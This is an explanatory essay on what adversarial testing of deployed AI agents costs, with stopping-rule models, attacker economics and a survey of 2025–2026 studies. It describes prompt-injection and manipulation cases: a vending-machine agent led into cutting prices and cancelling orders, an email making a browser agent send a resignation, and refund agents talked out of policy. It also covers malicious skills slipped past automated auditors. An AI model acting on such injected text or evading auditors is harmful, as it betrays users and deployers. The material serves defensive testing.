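# The economics of adversarial testing for deployed AI agents

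## What adversarial testing of an AI agent is and what it costs

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, recounts how AI companies took the term "red teaming" from the military and computer security. It found that in most exercises on generative AI, an organiser gathers a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to provoke bad behaviour and analyses the results. AI models can now write the attacks, run them in large numbers and score the results, so the price of a single attack has fallen steeply. The price of dealing with a successful attack has fallen much less. The economics of adversarial testing is largely about how much testing a firm should buy when attacks are cheap and repairs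 are not, and how much testing the law can require.

### Agents, developers and deployers

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, it can also send mail, run code or issue a refund. Ordinary software passes instructions to the model and carries out its tool calls. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and this software together, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

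The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent with its own customers, staff or data. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A firm can be both. For example, a retailer that commissions an agent and runs it under its own brand seems to fit each definition.

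A developer can test its model before release, but not the agent that a retailer later builds with it. The retailer adds the tools, customer records, permissions and refund policy, and much of what can go wrong depends on these. A trick that would only make a bare model write a bad sentence may make it send money once it has a payment tool. In *Securing the AI Agent*, which describes a testing framework from the Chinese company Tencent, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) write that such weaknesses appear only at runtime, through interaction, and that reading the source code will not generally reveal them. In its *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends that businesses red-team the applications they build on its models.

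*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI's attacking model targeted an AI agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker had three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It practised on a simulated copy and then achieved all three against the live agent. Testing the model alone could not have revealed these failures, because there would have been no prices or orders for it to change.

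Generic attacks are also a poor substitute for attacks tailored to the business. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, studied customers who try to talk an agent out of its refund or cancellation rules for their own benefit. Their automated attacker, which planned its persuasion around the specific policy, did better than generic methods such as emotional manipulation and coercion. A deployer who tests only with generic methods may overestimate how well its agent resists attack.

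### One automated test, step by step

The tester first chooses a forbidden outcome and states it concretely enough that a program can check whether it happened, such as "The agent sends a refund to an address that is not on the account." *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of such tests built around a simulated retail agent with a written policy, 33 tools and a database. In one scenario, the customer wants a refund as a new gift card sent to an outside email address, which the policy forbids without prior approval.

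A second AI model, the attacker, then plays the customer. It starts with a story, a persona and a set of escalating tactics, such as urgency or a claim that an earlier employee already said yes. Like a real customer, it sees only the agent's replies, not the policy or the list of tools. When the agent refuses, the attacker changes its approach. An attempt is one try at making the agent do something it should not, and here each attempt is a whole conversation. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment where a refund changes a test database and no money moves.

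In other tests the attacker reaches the agent indirectly, by planting text in an email or web page that the agent will read. The text is meant to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions, which is called prompt injection. A developer can also give its own attacker far more access to the agent than an outsider would have. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how this works for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacking model proposes a text, a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the attacking model revises the text. It repeats this several times before settling on a final attack. In one attack it found, an email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply.

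Hashemi Rad and colleagues score an agent by checking whether it called a forbidden tool and whether the database ended up in the state that correct handling would have left. A program can check both, except when free-text fields differ, such as the reason on a support ticket. A model then judges whether the two wordings state the same facts. In many scenarios, the simulated customer runs out of tactics and then asks for something the policy allows. An agent that resisted the fraud but refuses this request also fails, because otherwise an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of goals that the attacker reaches within a fixed number of attempts.

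A person reviews the attacks that succeeded and decides which findings are real, new and serious, a step called triage. Forty successful conversations may all exploit the same weakness, such as the agent accepting any claim that a manager has approved an exception.

The fix depends on who controls the model. OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent's model against the attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. A deployer that rents its model usually has to change what surrounds it, for example by rewriting the instructions, removing a tool, or adding a rule to the payment software that blocks refunds to new addresses whatever the agent requests. Promptfoo, the maker of a free testing tool, recommends such fixed permission rules in its guide *How to red team LLM Agents*, and advises assuming that the public can reach any tool the agent can reach. Finally, the tester reruns the successful attacks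 along with new variants, and adds ordinary requests to check that honest customers still get their refunds.

### The parts of the bill

Adversarial testing starts with set-up, which takes staff time even when the software is free. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested agents for prompt injection with AgentDojo, a free framework with simulated workplaces and ready-made attacks. CAISI's technical staff still spent several days repairing and extending the framework, according to the center's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

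AI now does some of this work. Help Net Security, in *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, reports on an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that takes goals in plain language, then picks, configures and runs the attacks. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. However, the target was a bare model, so nobody had to copy tools and customer records into a sandbox, and a comprehensive assessment takes closer to days, according to Dreadnode's own paper. Testing also requires someone who knows the business well enough to define a correct refund. Anthropic advises writing each test so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start.

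AI has made the largest difference to the price per attempt, and experiments have since measured it. When people write the attacks, the price is mostly wages, and OpenAI describes human red teaming as slow to design and run and hard to scale. When a model writes them, the tester pays a small amount for the computing used by both the attacker and the agent. Yang and colleagues treat every exchange with a hosted agent as an expense, so their framework limits the number of exchanges. It checks whether the agent has the relevant tool before attacking it, tries direct requests before elaborate ones, and stops once it has confirmed one instance of a given type of finding. The strongest attackers also have a large fixed cost. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red with as much computing power as some of its largest training runs of that stage, and keeps it in-house.

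Anthropic distinguishes between scoring by code, by a model and by human experts. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. A model can score open-ended answers, but it is more expensive than code and needs checking against human judgement. Human experts set the standard for quality but are the slowest and most expensive option. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov et al., 2026) calls the cost of human grading one of the main bottlenecks in evaluating language models. AI has therefore made scoring much cheaper where people used to do it, but has changed little where a database check was already enough.

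Triage has become the scarce skill. Help Net Security gives the example of a dashboard with 232 critical findings, some of which may be scoring-model errors and others risks the firm may decide to accept. An AI can group similar transcripts, but someone accountable for the business must still decide which findings matter. Fixing them also requires human judgment. A coding agent can quickly draft the change to the payment software, but managers must decide whether to refuse a class of refunds that some honest customers rely on. Retesting costs little once the test exists, though it takes more runs than one might expect, for reasons explained below.

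The handling cost of a weakness is what a firm spends to triage, fix and retest it. Cheap attempts don't directly lower this cost, and they increase the number of weaknesses the firm has to handle.

### Free tools and list prices

A deployer can get the software itself for nothing. Agent Security Index, in *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), compared ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms in November 2026. Four of the main free ones are these:

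| Tool | Maker | Licence | Latest release | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI | MIT | 25 October 2026 | Testing a whole application or agent at every change |
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | 16 October 2026 | Scanning a model for known kinds of failure |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | 4 September 2026 | Scripted attacks over several turns, run by a security team |
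| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | MIT | 7 November 2026 | General evaluation of models and agents |

Promptfoo's free edition covers red teaming up to 10,000 probes a month, and the company quotes prices for larger plans on request, according to its price list, *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. A probe is one request to the system under test, so the free allowance covers about 1,000 ten-message conversations. Among the six commercial platforms, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. It offers a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. OpenAI sells a managed red-teaming service to enterprise customers.

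These prices exclude most of the total cost. In Promptfoo's walkthrough in *How to red team LLM applications*, generating the attacks takes about 5 minutes and running them takes about 15. By default, a GPT‑5 model scores the results, using the user's own OpenAI key. The user pays for that model, the agent's computing, and the staff who read the results.

### Fuzzing, bug bounties and penetration tests

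Firms faced a version of this problem long before AI agents, and records of three older practices show how firms dealt with it.

Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. It is the clearest earlier case of test attempts becoming almost free.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. The sponsor pays for each flaw, no matter how many attempts it took to find, and has to check which reports are valid.

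A penetration test is a commissioned attack on a system within an agreed scope and period. The client typically pays for the testers' time, whether or not they find anything.

All three are close precedents because the buyer has to weigh the cost of looking for problems against the cost of dealing with the ones found. Agents differ from conventional software in two ways that affect the cost of testing.

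An agent's behaviour varies between runs. It may refuse a request once and grant it the next time, whereas an input that crashes a program will usually crash it again. When CAISI tried five prompt-injection attacks on an agent using an October 2024 model, the average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt at each attack and 80 per cent with 25 attempts at each. This variation also makes fixes hard to confirm. If an attack still works one time in twenty and the runs are independent, ten retests will all miss it about 60 per cent of the time.

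It is also harder to say what counts as wrong. A crash is a failure under any company's policy, but whether a refund is wrong depends on the company's rules and the facts of the order. Even careful rules can give the wrong result. In a flight-booking test that Anthropic mentions, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, which the test recorded as a failure. Testers can avoid part of this problem by planting a unique string of characters where the agent should never fetch it, so that its appearance in a reply proves the breach. Yang and colleagues use this method to detect misuse of network tools. However, they rate the evidence as subjective when the question is whether a given user had the authority to see a record or trigger an action, and refund disputes often raise that kind of question.

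### A refund agent as an example

A hypothetical retailer runs an AI agent that answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds under a written policy. Each attempted attack on the agent costs $5 if a person writes it and $0.05 if a model does. Each unfixed weakness causes expected harm of $5,000 a year, which is the average loss after accounting for the chance that nobody exploits it. The handling cost is $2,500 per weakness, whether a person or a model found it.

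All four figures are invented for illustration, but they match the cost pattern described above. An attempt by a model costs one-hundredth as much as an attempt by a person, while the cost of handling a weakness stays the same. For the $2,500 it takes to handle one weakness, the retailer could buy 500 attempts from people or 50,000 from a model.

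## Economic models of how much to test

A firm should keep testing until the next attempt costs more than the expected loss it averts, net of repair costs. In the refund example, a weakness causes $5,000 of harm if left unfixed and costs $2,500 to repair, so finding it is worth $2,500. An attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing such a weakness is worth $2.50. The retailer should run that attempt if it costs $0.05, but not if it costs $5. Easy weaknesses tend to turn up early, so the chance of finding another falls as testing goes on, and eventually even a very cheap attempt costs more than it is worth.

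### Where the rule comes from

Software engineers worked out versions of this rule decades ago to decide when to release a program. Okumoto and Goel published a standard one in 1980. Models of this type, such as the one in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009), weigh the cost of testing against the money saved by fixing faults before release, when fixes usually cost much less. If a week of testing costs $10,000 and each early fix saves $2,000, testing should stop once it finds fewer than five faults a week. A program that would yield fewer than that from the start isn't worth testing at all. If late fixes cost more than the system is worth, the firm does best not to use it, which for the retailer would mean taking the refund tool away from its agent.

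A firm doesn't know how many bugs its program contains. In 1988, Dalal and Mallows showed how to estimate the number from the slowdown in new discoveries, and how to update the decision about when to stop as testing continues. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) applies their rule to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs, where catching a bug before release saves a fifth of the cost of a day's testing. The best time to stop was after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left, about a fifth of the total. Another day would have found about five more bugs, saving only about as much as the testing cost.

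Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* gives the model closest to testing an agent. Its rule is to keep fuzzing until the cost of finding and managing the next bug exceeds the cost of responding to a vulnerability multiplied by the chance that outsiders would find or exploit it.

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) applies the same reasoning to security budgets. In its model, each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before. The firm should spend until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss, and spend nothing if the first dollar prevents less than that. For two broad families of curves relating spending to breach probability, the best budget never exceeds 37 per cent of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. Mathematicians later extended this limit to many more curves, according to *Investing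 in Cybersecurity*, though it doesn't hold for every curve.

The Gordon-Loeb model doesn't separate finding weaknesses from fixing them, so it is a poor guide to how cheaper test attacks affect a security budget. In one of its formulas, if the best budget starts at 25 per cent of the expected loss, it drops below 5 per cent when every dollar becomes a hundred times as productive. But AI mostly lowers the cost of attempting attacks, and in that case a firm may need a larger budget.

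### The refund agent at two prices

The discovery curve is the number of distinct weaknesses found as a function of attempts made. If N attempts on the refund agent find log₂(N) weaknesses, each doubling of attempts exposes one more, so 1,024 attempts find ten and 2,048 find eleven. The logarithmic curve is an assumption, although fuzzing experiments have measured a similar exponential rise in the effort needed for new finds.

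After N attempts, the next one has a chance of about 1/(N ln 2) of exposing something new, where ln 2 is roughly 0.693. If v is the net value of a find and c the price of an attempt, the retailer should stop when v/(N ln 2) = c. The best number of attempts is therefore N* = v/(c ln 2). With v at $2,500, the two prices give these results:

| | $5 per attempt | $0.05 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 721 | 72,135 |
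| Attack spending | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Weaknesses found | 9.5 | 16.1 |
| Handling costs | $23,700 | $40,300 |
| Harm averted | $47,500 | $80,700 |
| Net gain | $20,100 | $36,700 |

Attack spending is the same in both columns because the retailer buys a hundred times as many attempts at a hundredth of the price. The extra attempts find about seven more weaknesses, and the retailer's total bill rises from about $27,300 to $44,000, with all of the increase going to triage and repair. The net gain still rises by more than 80 per cent.

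The retailer doesn't need to run exactly the optimal number of attempts. At either price, running half that number would reduce its net gain by about $700, and running twice that number would reduce it by about $1,100.

In practice, a tester has to judge from recent results whether faults have become too rare to justify more checks. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on image classifiers. Each check cost 1 unit and each fault was worth 20, so testing should stop when fewer than 5 per cent of checks revealed a fault. On one classifier, the rule found 79 per cent of 1,196 faults after checking 23.5 per cent of the images, and it produced 19 per cent more net value than checking them all. But the rate of finds fell in steps, and the rule stopped too early. Waiting for 50 checks in a row without a fault found 90 per cent of the faults and increased net value by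 another 10 per cent. The study didn't test agents, but people who do have the same reason to keep testing when faults first become scarce.

### When the assumptions change

A better attacker can raise the discovery curve in two ways, which have very different effects on cost. If a new model gets as much from one attempt as the old one got from ten, the best number of attempts stays the same and the retailer finds about three more weaknesses. If the new model instead exposes kinds of weakness that the old one missed, so that any given number of attempts finds twice as many weaknesses, the retailer should double its attempts at a price of $0.05 per attempt. It would then find about 34 weaknesses, and handling them would cost about $86,000.

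Testers can't rule out the larger jump from their own results. Microsoft explains that a class of rare bugs doesn't appear on the curve until the fuzzer has run long enough to hit one. A new five-line fuzzer can find many good bugs in a product even after an elaborate fuzzer seemed to have found them all. This is a reason to vary the fuzzers rather than run one for longer, and the same advice seems to apply to attacking models.

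The shape of the discovery-rate curve matters even more than its height. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) model the discovery rate as falling with the number of attempts so far, n, in proportion to n^(−α). A low α describes a creative tester that keeps finding new things. They take α to be between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for the crowd in a bug bounty programme.

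The modest gain of seven weaknesses in the refund example depends heavily on the assumed curve. The example corresponds to α = 1, the borderline case where attack spending doesn't depend on the price. At α = 2, a hundredfold price cut would lower the best attack spending by nine-tenths and reveal almost no new weaknesses. At α = 0.4, the same cut would raise the number of weaknesses worth finding a thousandfold. No real agent has that many, so the retailer would run out of weaknesses to find or staff to fix them.

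Weaknesses also differ in how much harm they cause. Suppose half cause $9,000 of harm and half cause $1,000, which keeps the average at $5,000, and that handling each one costs $500 for triage and $2,000 for repair. The retailer can leave the mild ones unfixed after triage, which raises the average value of a find from $2,500 to $3,000 and justifies a fifth more attempts. But if the weaknesses that are hardest to find are mostly mild, it should stop earlier.

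False alarms reduce the value of testing. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines a campaign in which an Anthropic model produced 112 reports on the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities and rejected about four reports for each one it accepted. If the retailer had the same ratio and spent $200 dismissing each false alarm, the value of a real find would drop to about $1,700 and the best number of attempts would fall by a third. At about $610 per false alarm, testing would be worth nothing even if attempts were free.

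Errors by the scoring model can be worse, because they accumulate with every attempt. If the scorer wrongly flags one attempt in a thousand and each false flag takes $200 worth of a person's time to clear, review adds an average of $0.20 to the cost of each attempt. With review included, the cost per attempt falls from $5.20 to $0.25, about twentyfold instead of a hundredfold, and the reduction yields between four and five more weaknesses instead of seven. Spending money on a more accurate scorer may then help more than making the attacker cheaper.

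### Harm to outsiders

So far the retailer has borne all the harm. But a manipulated agent might reveal a customer's address to a stalker or send fraudulent mail to strangers, and the retailer may never pay for that. The Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such spillovers may make it rational for firms to invest less in security than would be best for society.

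If the retailer bears 60 per cent of the harm, an unfixed weakness costs it $3,000. Handling a find still costs $2,500, so each find is worth only $500 to the retailer. At $5 per attempt, it stops after 144 attempts with about seven weaknesses found, although 721 attempts would be best for society as a whole. At $0.05 per attempt, it makes about 14,400 attempts and finds nearly 14 weaknesses. At either price, it finds 2.3 fewer weaknesses than would be best for society.

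A firm that bears less than half of the harm doesn't test, even if attacks are free. At a 40 per cent share, fixing a weakness saves the firm $2,000 but costs it $2,500, so it gains nothing by knowing about the weakness. It would start testing if its share rose above half, or if fixing a weakness cost less than $2,000. This is one reason it matters whose losses count in a legal test such as the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent.

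### Attackers use the same tools

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple break-even model for profit-seeking criminals. The value of an attack is the profit per victim multiplied by the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the weakness and building the exploit. The model explains why criminals have mostly left obscure software alone. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper. When AI lowers the cost of the search, small targets become profitable. An agent that one retailer has built for its own refund policy is one such target, and a weakness in an agent product that hundreds of retailers use is even more attractive.

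The stopping rule determines how much an attacker must spend to break in. Suppose the attacker's attempts resemble the retailer's and cost the same. At $5 per attempt, the retailer stops when an attempt has a 1-in-500 chance of finding something new. The attacker then faces the same odds and must spend $2,500 on average to find an unfixed weakness. At $0.05 per attempt, the retailer continues until the odds are 1 in 50,000, and the attacker must again spend $2,500 on average. A thief who could steal only $1,000 would expect to lose money at either price.

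That protection disappears if only the attacker takes advantage of the lower price. If the retailer stays at 721 attempts, the attacker can expect to find a weakness for about $25. A firm may therefore have to run a hundred times as many attempts to remain as costly to attack as before. Harm to outsiders also makes attacks cheaper, because a retailer that bears 60 per cent of the harm stops testing early enough for an attacker to break in for $500.

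In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), the defender commits to how fast it will find and fix weaknesses and how fast it will repair the system after a break-in. The attacker observes both rates and decides how hard to search for weaknesses. Attacking stops being worthwhile once the product of the two rates reaches a threshold. If attacks become a hundred times cheaper, the threshold rises a hundredfold, and a defender that was just at the old threshold could reach the new one by becoming ten times as fast at both tasks.

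Full deterrence isn't always the defender's best choice. In the model, for a given speed of repair, it is worthwhile when preventive work is cheap relative to the attacker's costs and the defender has much more to lose than the attacker has to gain. Otherwise, the defender rationally accepts some attacks. Lowering both sides' costs equally would not change this comparison, but AI has lowered the cost of attacking more than the cost of fixing the problems a defender finds. Because preventive work includes those fixes, deterrence becomes harder to justify.

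Microsoft notes that state-backed groups with political or military aims will keep searching for flaws well past the break-even point where a profit-minded company stops. Lohn and Jackson add that creative discovery tools may help attackers more than defenders. A simple fuzzer soon stops finding new flaws, so a developer who runs it before release leaves little for others to find with the same tool, whereas a creative tool always leaves some flaws undiscovered.

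### When repair capacity sets the limit

The refund example assumes that the retailer can handle as many weaknesses as it finds, at $2,500 each. If its staff can repair only ten a year, a low price per attempt is worth much less. At $5 per attempt the limit doesn't matter, because the retailer finds 9.5 weaknesses. At $0.05 it should stop after 1,024 attempts, which cost about $51, so the hundredfold price cut yields only half a weakness more. Finding an eleventh would cost another $51, while being able to repair it would be worth $2,500.

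Pesoli and colleagues, two of whose firms sell security products, argue that software security as a whole is moving in this direction. They divide the cost of a campaign into generating candidate reports, validating them, showing their impact, preparing fixes, and reviewing and releasing those fixes. AI has made the early stages much cheaper. In one Anthropic campaign, a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If that means 24 to 48 findings, each cost at most about $400 to $800. For the Firefox reports, Pesoli and colleagues estimate that validation alone might cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, assuming each report takes half an hour to two hours of expert time. These figures are illustrative because neither company published its staff hours, but they suggest that validating a vulnerability can easily cost as much as finding it.

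The same paper gives evidence that the limit can change. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, using a system that removed duplicates, tracked bugs and tested patches. Volunteer projects lack the staff for this work, and Pesoli and colleagues want companies that search open-source code to send maintainers validated findings with proposed fixes.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) treats repairs as a queue. If valid findings arrive faster than staff can fix them, the backlog grows and staff get worse at picking out the urgent ones. Faghani simulated a network of 260 systems with discovery running at eight times its usual rate. Doubling repair capacity left an average backlog of 0.33 weaknesses per system. Weakening the connections between systems by 60 per cent, so that a break-in spread less easily, left a backlog of 0.88 and a higher overall risk. Because the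 inputs are assumptions, the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

Faghani's model also suggests that the worst of the overload may be temporary. Once faster discovery has exhausted the existing weaknesses, findings can arrive only as fast as the firm creates new weaknesses. For an agent, each new tool, model or refund policy may add some. A retailer that changes its agent every week therefore needs a larger permanent repair capacity than one that rarely changes it.

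A firm can also make better use of its existing repair capacity by fixing the most severe vulnerabilities first. *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (2026) estimates that doing so, with no extra staff, would have shortened the wait for critical ones by 227 days at the Apache software projects and 59 days at Mozilla. Under this approach, the retailer with ten repair slots has a reason to test beyond 1,024 attempts after all, since a serious new flaw can take the slot of a mild one.

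Installing a fix may take longer than writing it. Lohn and Jackson estimate that, when a vulnerability becomes public before a patch exists, the share of systems open to a working exploit peaks at 41 per cent after 55 days, mostly because users are slow to install patches. Faster installation would help far more than faster patch writing. A retailer that runs a single copy of its agent can install a fix at once, but a developer whose customers each run their own version has to wait for them to install it.

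## Experiments that measure the price of automated attacks

The refund example assumes that an attempt by an AI model costs $0.05. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this is roughly right, although the published prices usually include only what researchers paid to use AI models and leave out the cost of their own time.

### What the studies paid

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of costs. It presents PIMiner, an automated attacker for prompt injection that keeps notes on what worked and reuses them on new targets. The researchers trained it on eight pairings of a benchmark with a target model. Each pairing had 20 tasks, and PIMiner could make up to ten attempts at each.

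The reported training cost of about $20 covers only the fees for running the target models. PIMiner ran on Claude Opus 4.7 under a subscription, and that usage would have cost about $127 at list price. Including it brings the total to about $147 for at most 1,600 attempts, or at least 9 cents per attempt.

Wang and colleagues compare their $20 with more than $100 for methods that train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attacks. These methods typically send about 10,000 queries to the target. The two figures are comparable because both count only the target's fees and omit the attacker's computing. PIMiner's larger advantage may be that its notes work on models it has not been used on before, where a model trained by reinforcement learning often does poorly. A firm that tests many agents could then spread PIMiner's training cost over all of them.

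After training, PIMiner had ten attempts at each of 21 tasks from one benchmark and 30 from another. Against agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded on 76 per cent of tasks from the first benchmark and 87 per cent from the second. Against GPT-5.1, the figures were 62 and 53 per cent. Against Claude Opus 4.5, it succeeded on one task from each benchmark.

In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) automated the design of the attacker. GPT-5 wrote several attack programs in each generation, and software kept the best one as an example for the next. A search of ten generations took five days and cost $500 to $1,000, nearly all of it for graphics processors and about $10 for GPT-5. The targets were small open chat models, not agents, and an attack succeeded if it got a harmful answer. The best programs succeeded on 96 to 100 per cent of the test requests.

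A search like this has a fixed cost, and whether it is worth the money depends on how much it improves the attacker. If it made the attacker ten times as effective per attempt, the attacker would reveal about three more weaknesses in the refund agent, which would repay a $1,000 search several times over.

In *Proteus*, Zhou (2026) attacked the automated auditors that check "skills", which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. The attacker had five rounds to get a malicious skill past the auditor and cause verified harm in a sandbox. Zhou capped spending at $50 per run. Across eight set-ups with 20 starting skills each, the attacker succeeded with 40 to 90 per cent of the skills. In one set-up, Microsoft's free tool PyRIT, run in its default mode, succeeded with 5 of the 20 skills in five rounds, while Proteus succeeded with 16. One attacker can therefore succeed about three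 times as often as another in the same number of attempts, so an attacker that costs less per attempt may cost more per success.

The three-hour test of Llama Scout described earlier comes from Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. All three work for Dreadnode, whose platform the testing agent uses. The agent ran 7,727 trials, or about 43 a minute, but the paper gives no dollar cost. They say the agent shortens the work from weeks to hours, but they did not time experts on the same job, and the "weeks" are the company's own estimate of how long manual work takes. The success rate is also uncertain, because the paper reports 85 per cent overall but its breakdown lists 401 full successes in 674 attacks, about 60 per cent.

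Two other studies measured the cost of using AI agents to attack ordinary software. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten exercises that the security firms Irregular and Wiz modelled on real flaws. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used 39 exercises from hacking competitions.

| Study | Date | Target | Price | What it includes | What it leaves out |
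|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | August 2026 | Simulated agents | $20, or $147 at list price | Model fees for training the attacker | Later tests, staff time; the $20 also omits the attacker's own fees |
| Zhou | May 2026 | Auditors of agent skills | At most $50 per run | Model fees | Sandbox, staff time |
| Yuan and colleagues | 2026 | Small open chat models | $500–$1,000 per search | Graphics processors, $10 of model fees | Later tests, staff time |
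| Dheekonda and colleagues | May 2026 | Llama Scout, a chat model | About 3 hours; no dollar figure | Running and scoring the attacks | Computing, human review |
| Irregular and Wiz | Mid-to-late 2025 | Ten web security exercises | Under $50 | Model fees | Staff time |
| Kassianik and colleagues | July 2026 | 39 hacking exercises | $1.16 per exercise solved by GPT-5.5 | Model fees | Infrastructure, human review |

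The prices in the table are for different things, so ranking them would be misleading. A firm that pays for a training run or a search gets an attacker it can reuse, while the last two rows list the cost of solving particular exercises.

The retailer doesn't need a very precise estimate of the price per attempt. On the logarithmic curve assumed earlier, raising the price from $0.05 to $0.50 would reduce the number of weaknesses worth finding from about 16 to 13.

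### Are the comparisons with people fair?

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Dreadnode paper, is the largest comparison of manual and automated attacks. It covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. Participants who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked by hand. These rates count each participant once per challenge, however many attempts they made.

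The participants chose their own methods, and only 3 to 5 per cent automated anything. People who can automate an attack are probably better attackers to begin with. Those who relied on automation alone succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time, while those who combined it with manual work succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time. Manual work may have added little, or people may have combined methods on the challenges they found hardest. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, and the success rates don't show what either approach cost.

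The most quoted price comparison comes from the Irregular and Wiz tests. Goldman's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) reports that AI agents solved nine of the ten exercises for under $50 in model fees, and that human researchers would typically charge close to $100,000 for such work. According to SC Media's *AI agents solve 9 of 10 web security CTF challenges*, the firms ran the tests in mid-to-late 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

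The $50 is a measured cost, but the $100,000 is a typical market price. Researchers who earn that much from real companies also have to cover the time they spend on searches that find nothing, whereas every target in the exercises contained a flaw. When the firms gave the agents a broader area to search, the agents performed worse and costs doubled, although a success still cost only $1 to $10, according to Irregular. The human tester concentrated on promising leads, while the agents jumped between parts of the site.

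Even so, the gap is too large for an unfair baseline to explain all of it. If the human figure were twenty times too high, people would still cost a hundred times as much as the agents, the same ratio as in the refund example.

Comparisons of success rates have a similar problem. PIMiner succeeded on 28.6 per cent of tasks at its first attempt against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while people in a public competition averaged 1.0 per cent. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, explain why such averages mislead. Open competitions attract many beginners, and some people submit the same text repeatedly, so the average is a poor measure of what an expert can do. They add that an automated method may need orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still be faster or find more. PIMiner had also practised on other tasks from the same benchmark.

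Some "human" baselines consist only of prompts that people wrote earlier. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated attacker with such prompts. The prompts succeeded on 8 per cent of requests to the open model gpt-oss-120B, and the automated attacker on 90 per cent. A person who could read the model's refusals and try again would probably have done better than the prompts.

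Comparisons between agents and people also depend on how skilled the people are. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI agents of April 2026 made hacking much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had. In an earlier study by their organisation, RAND, participants struggled even with AI assistance and almost never solved the harder challenges. An agent looks far better beside these participants than beside professional testers.

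A fair test would give experts and an automated attacker the same agent to attack and the same goals, record all hours and fees, and count distinct weaknesses after review. None of these studies did all of that. Security Boulevard's *For $18 an Hour Stanford's AI Agent Bested Most Human Pen Testers in Study* (2025) reports that an agent costing $18 an hour beat most human testers on ordinary software but raised more false alarms than they did.

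### What a larger budget buys

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The weakest of their four target models, Qwen3-8B, gave a nearly complete harmful answer to every request within 10 attempts. Against the strongest, gpt-oss-120B, 40 per cent of requests succeeded within 10 attempts, 74 per cent within 50 and 90 per cent within 100.

Each doubling of attempts on the strongest model added about 15 percentage points, both before and after the fiftieth attempt. This is close to the logarithmic curve assumed for the refund agent, although that curve measures distinct weaknesses and this one measures requests.

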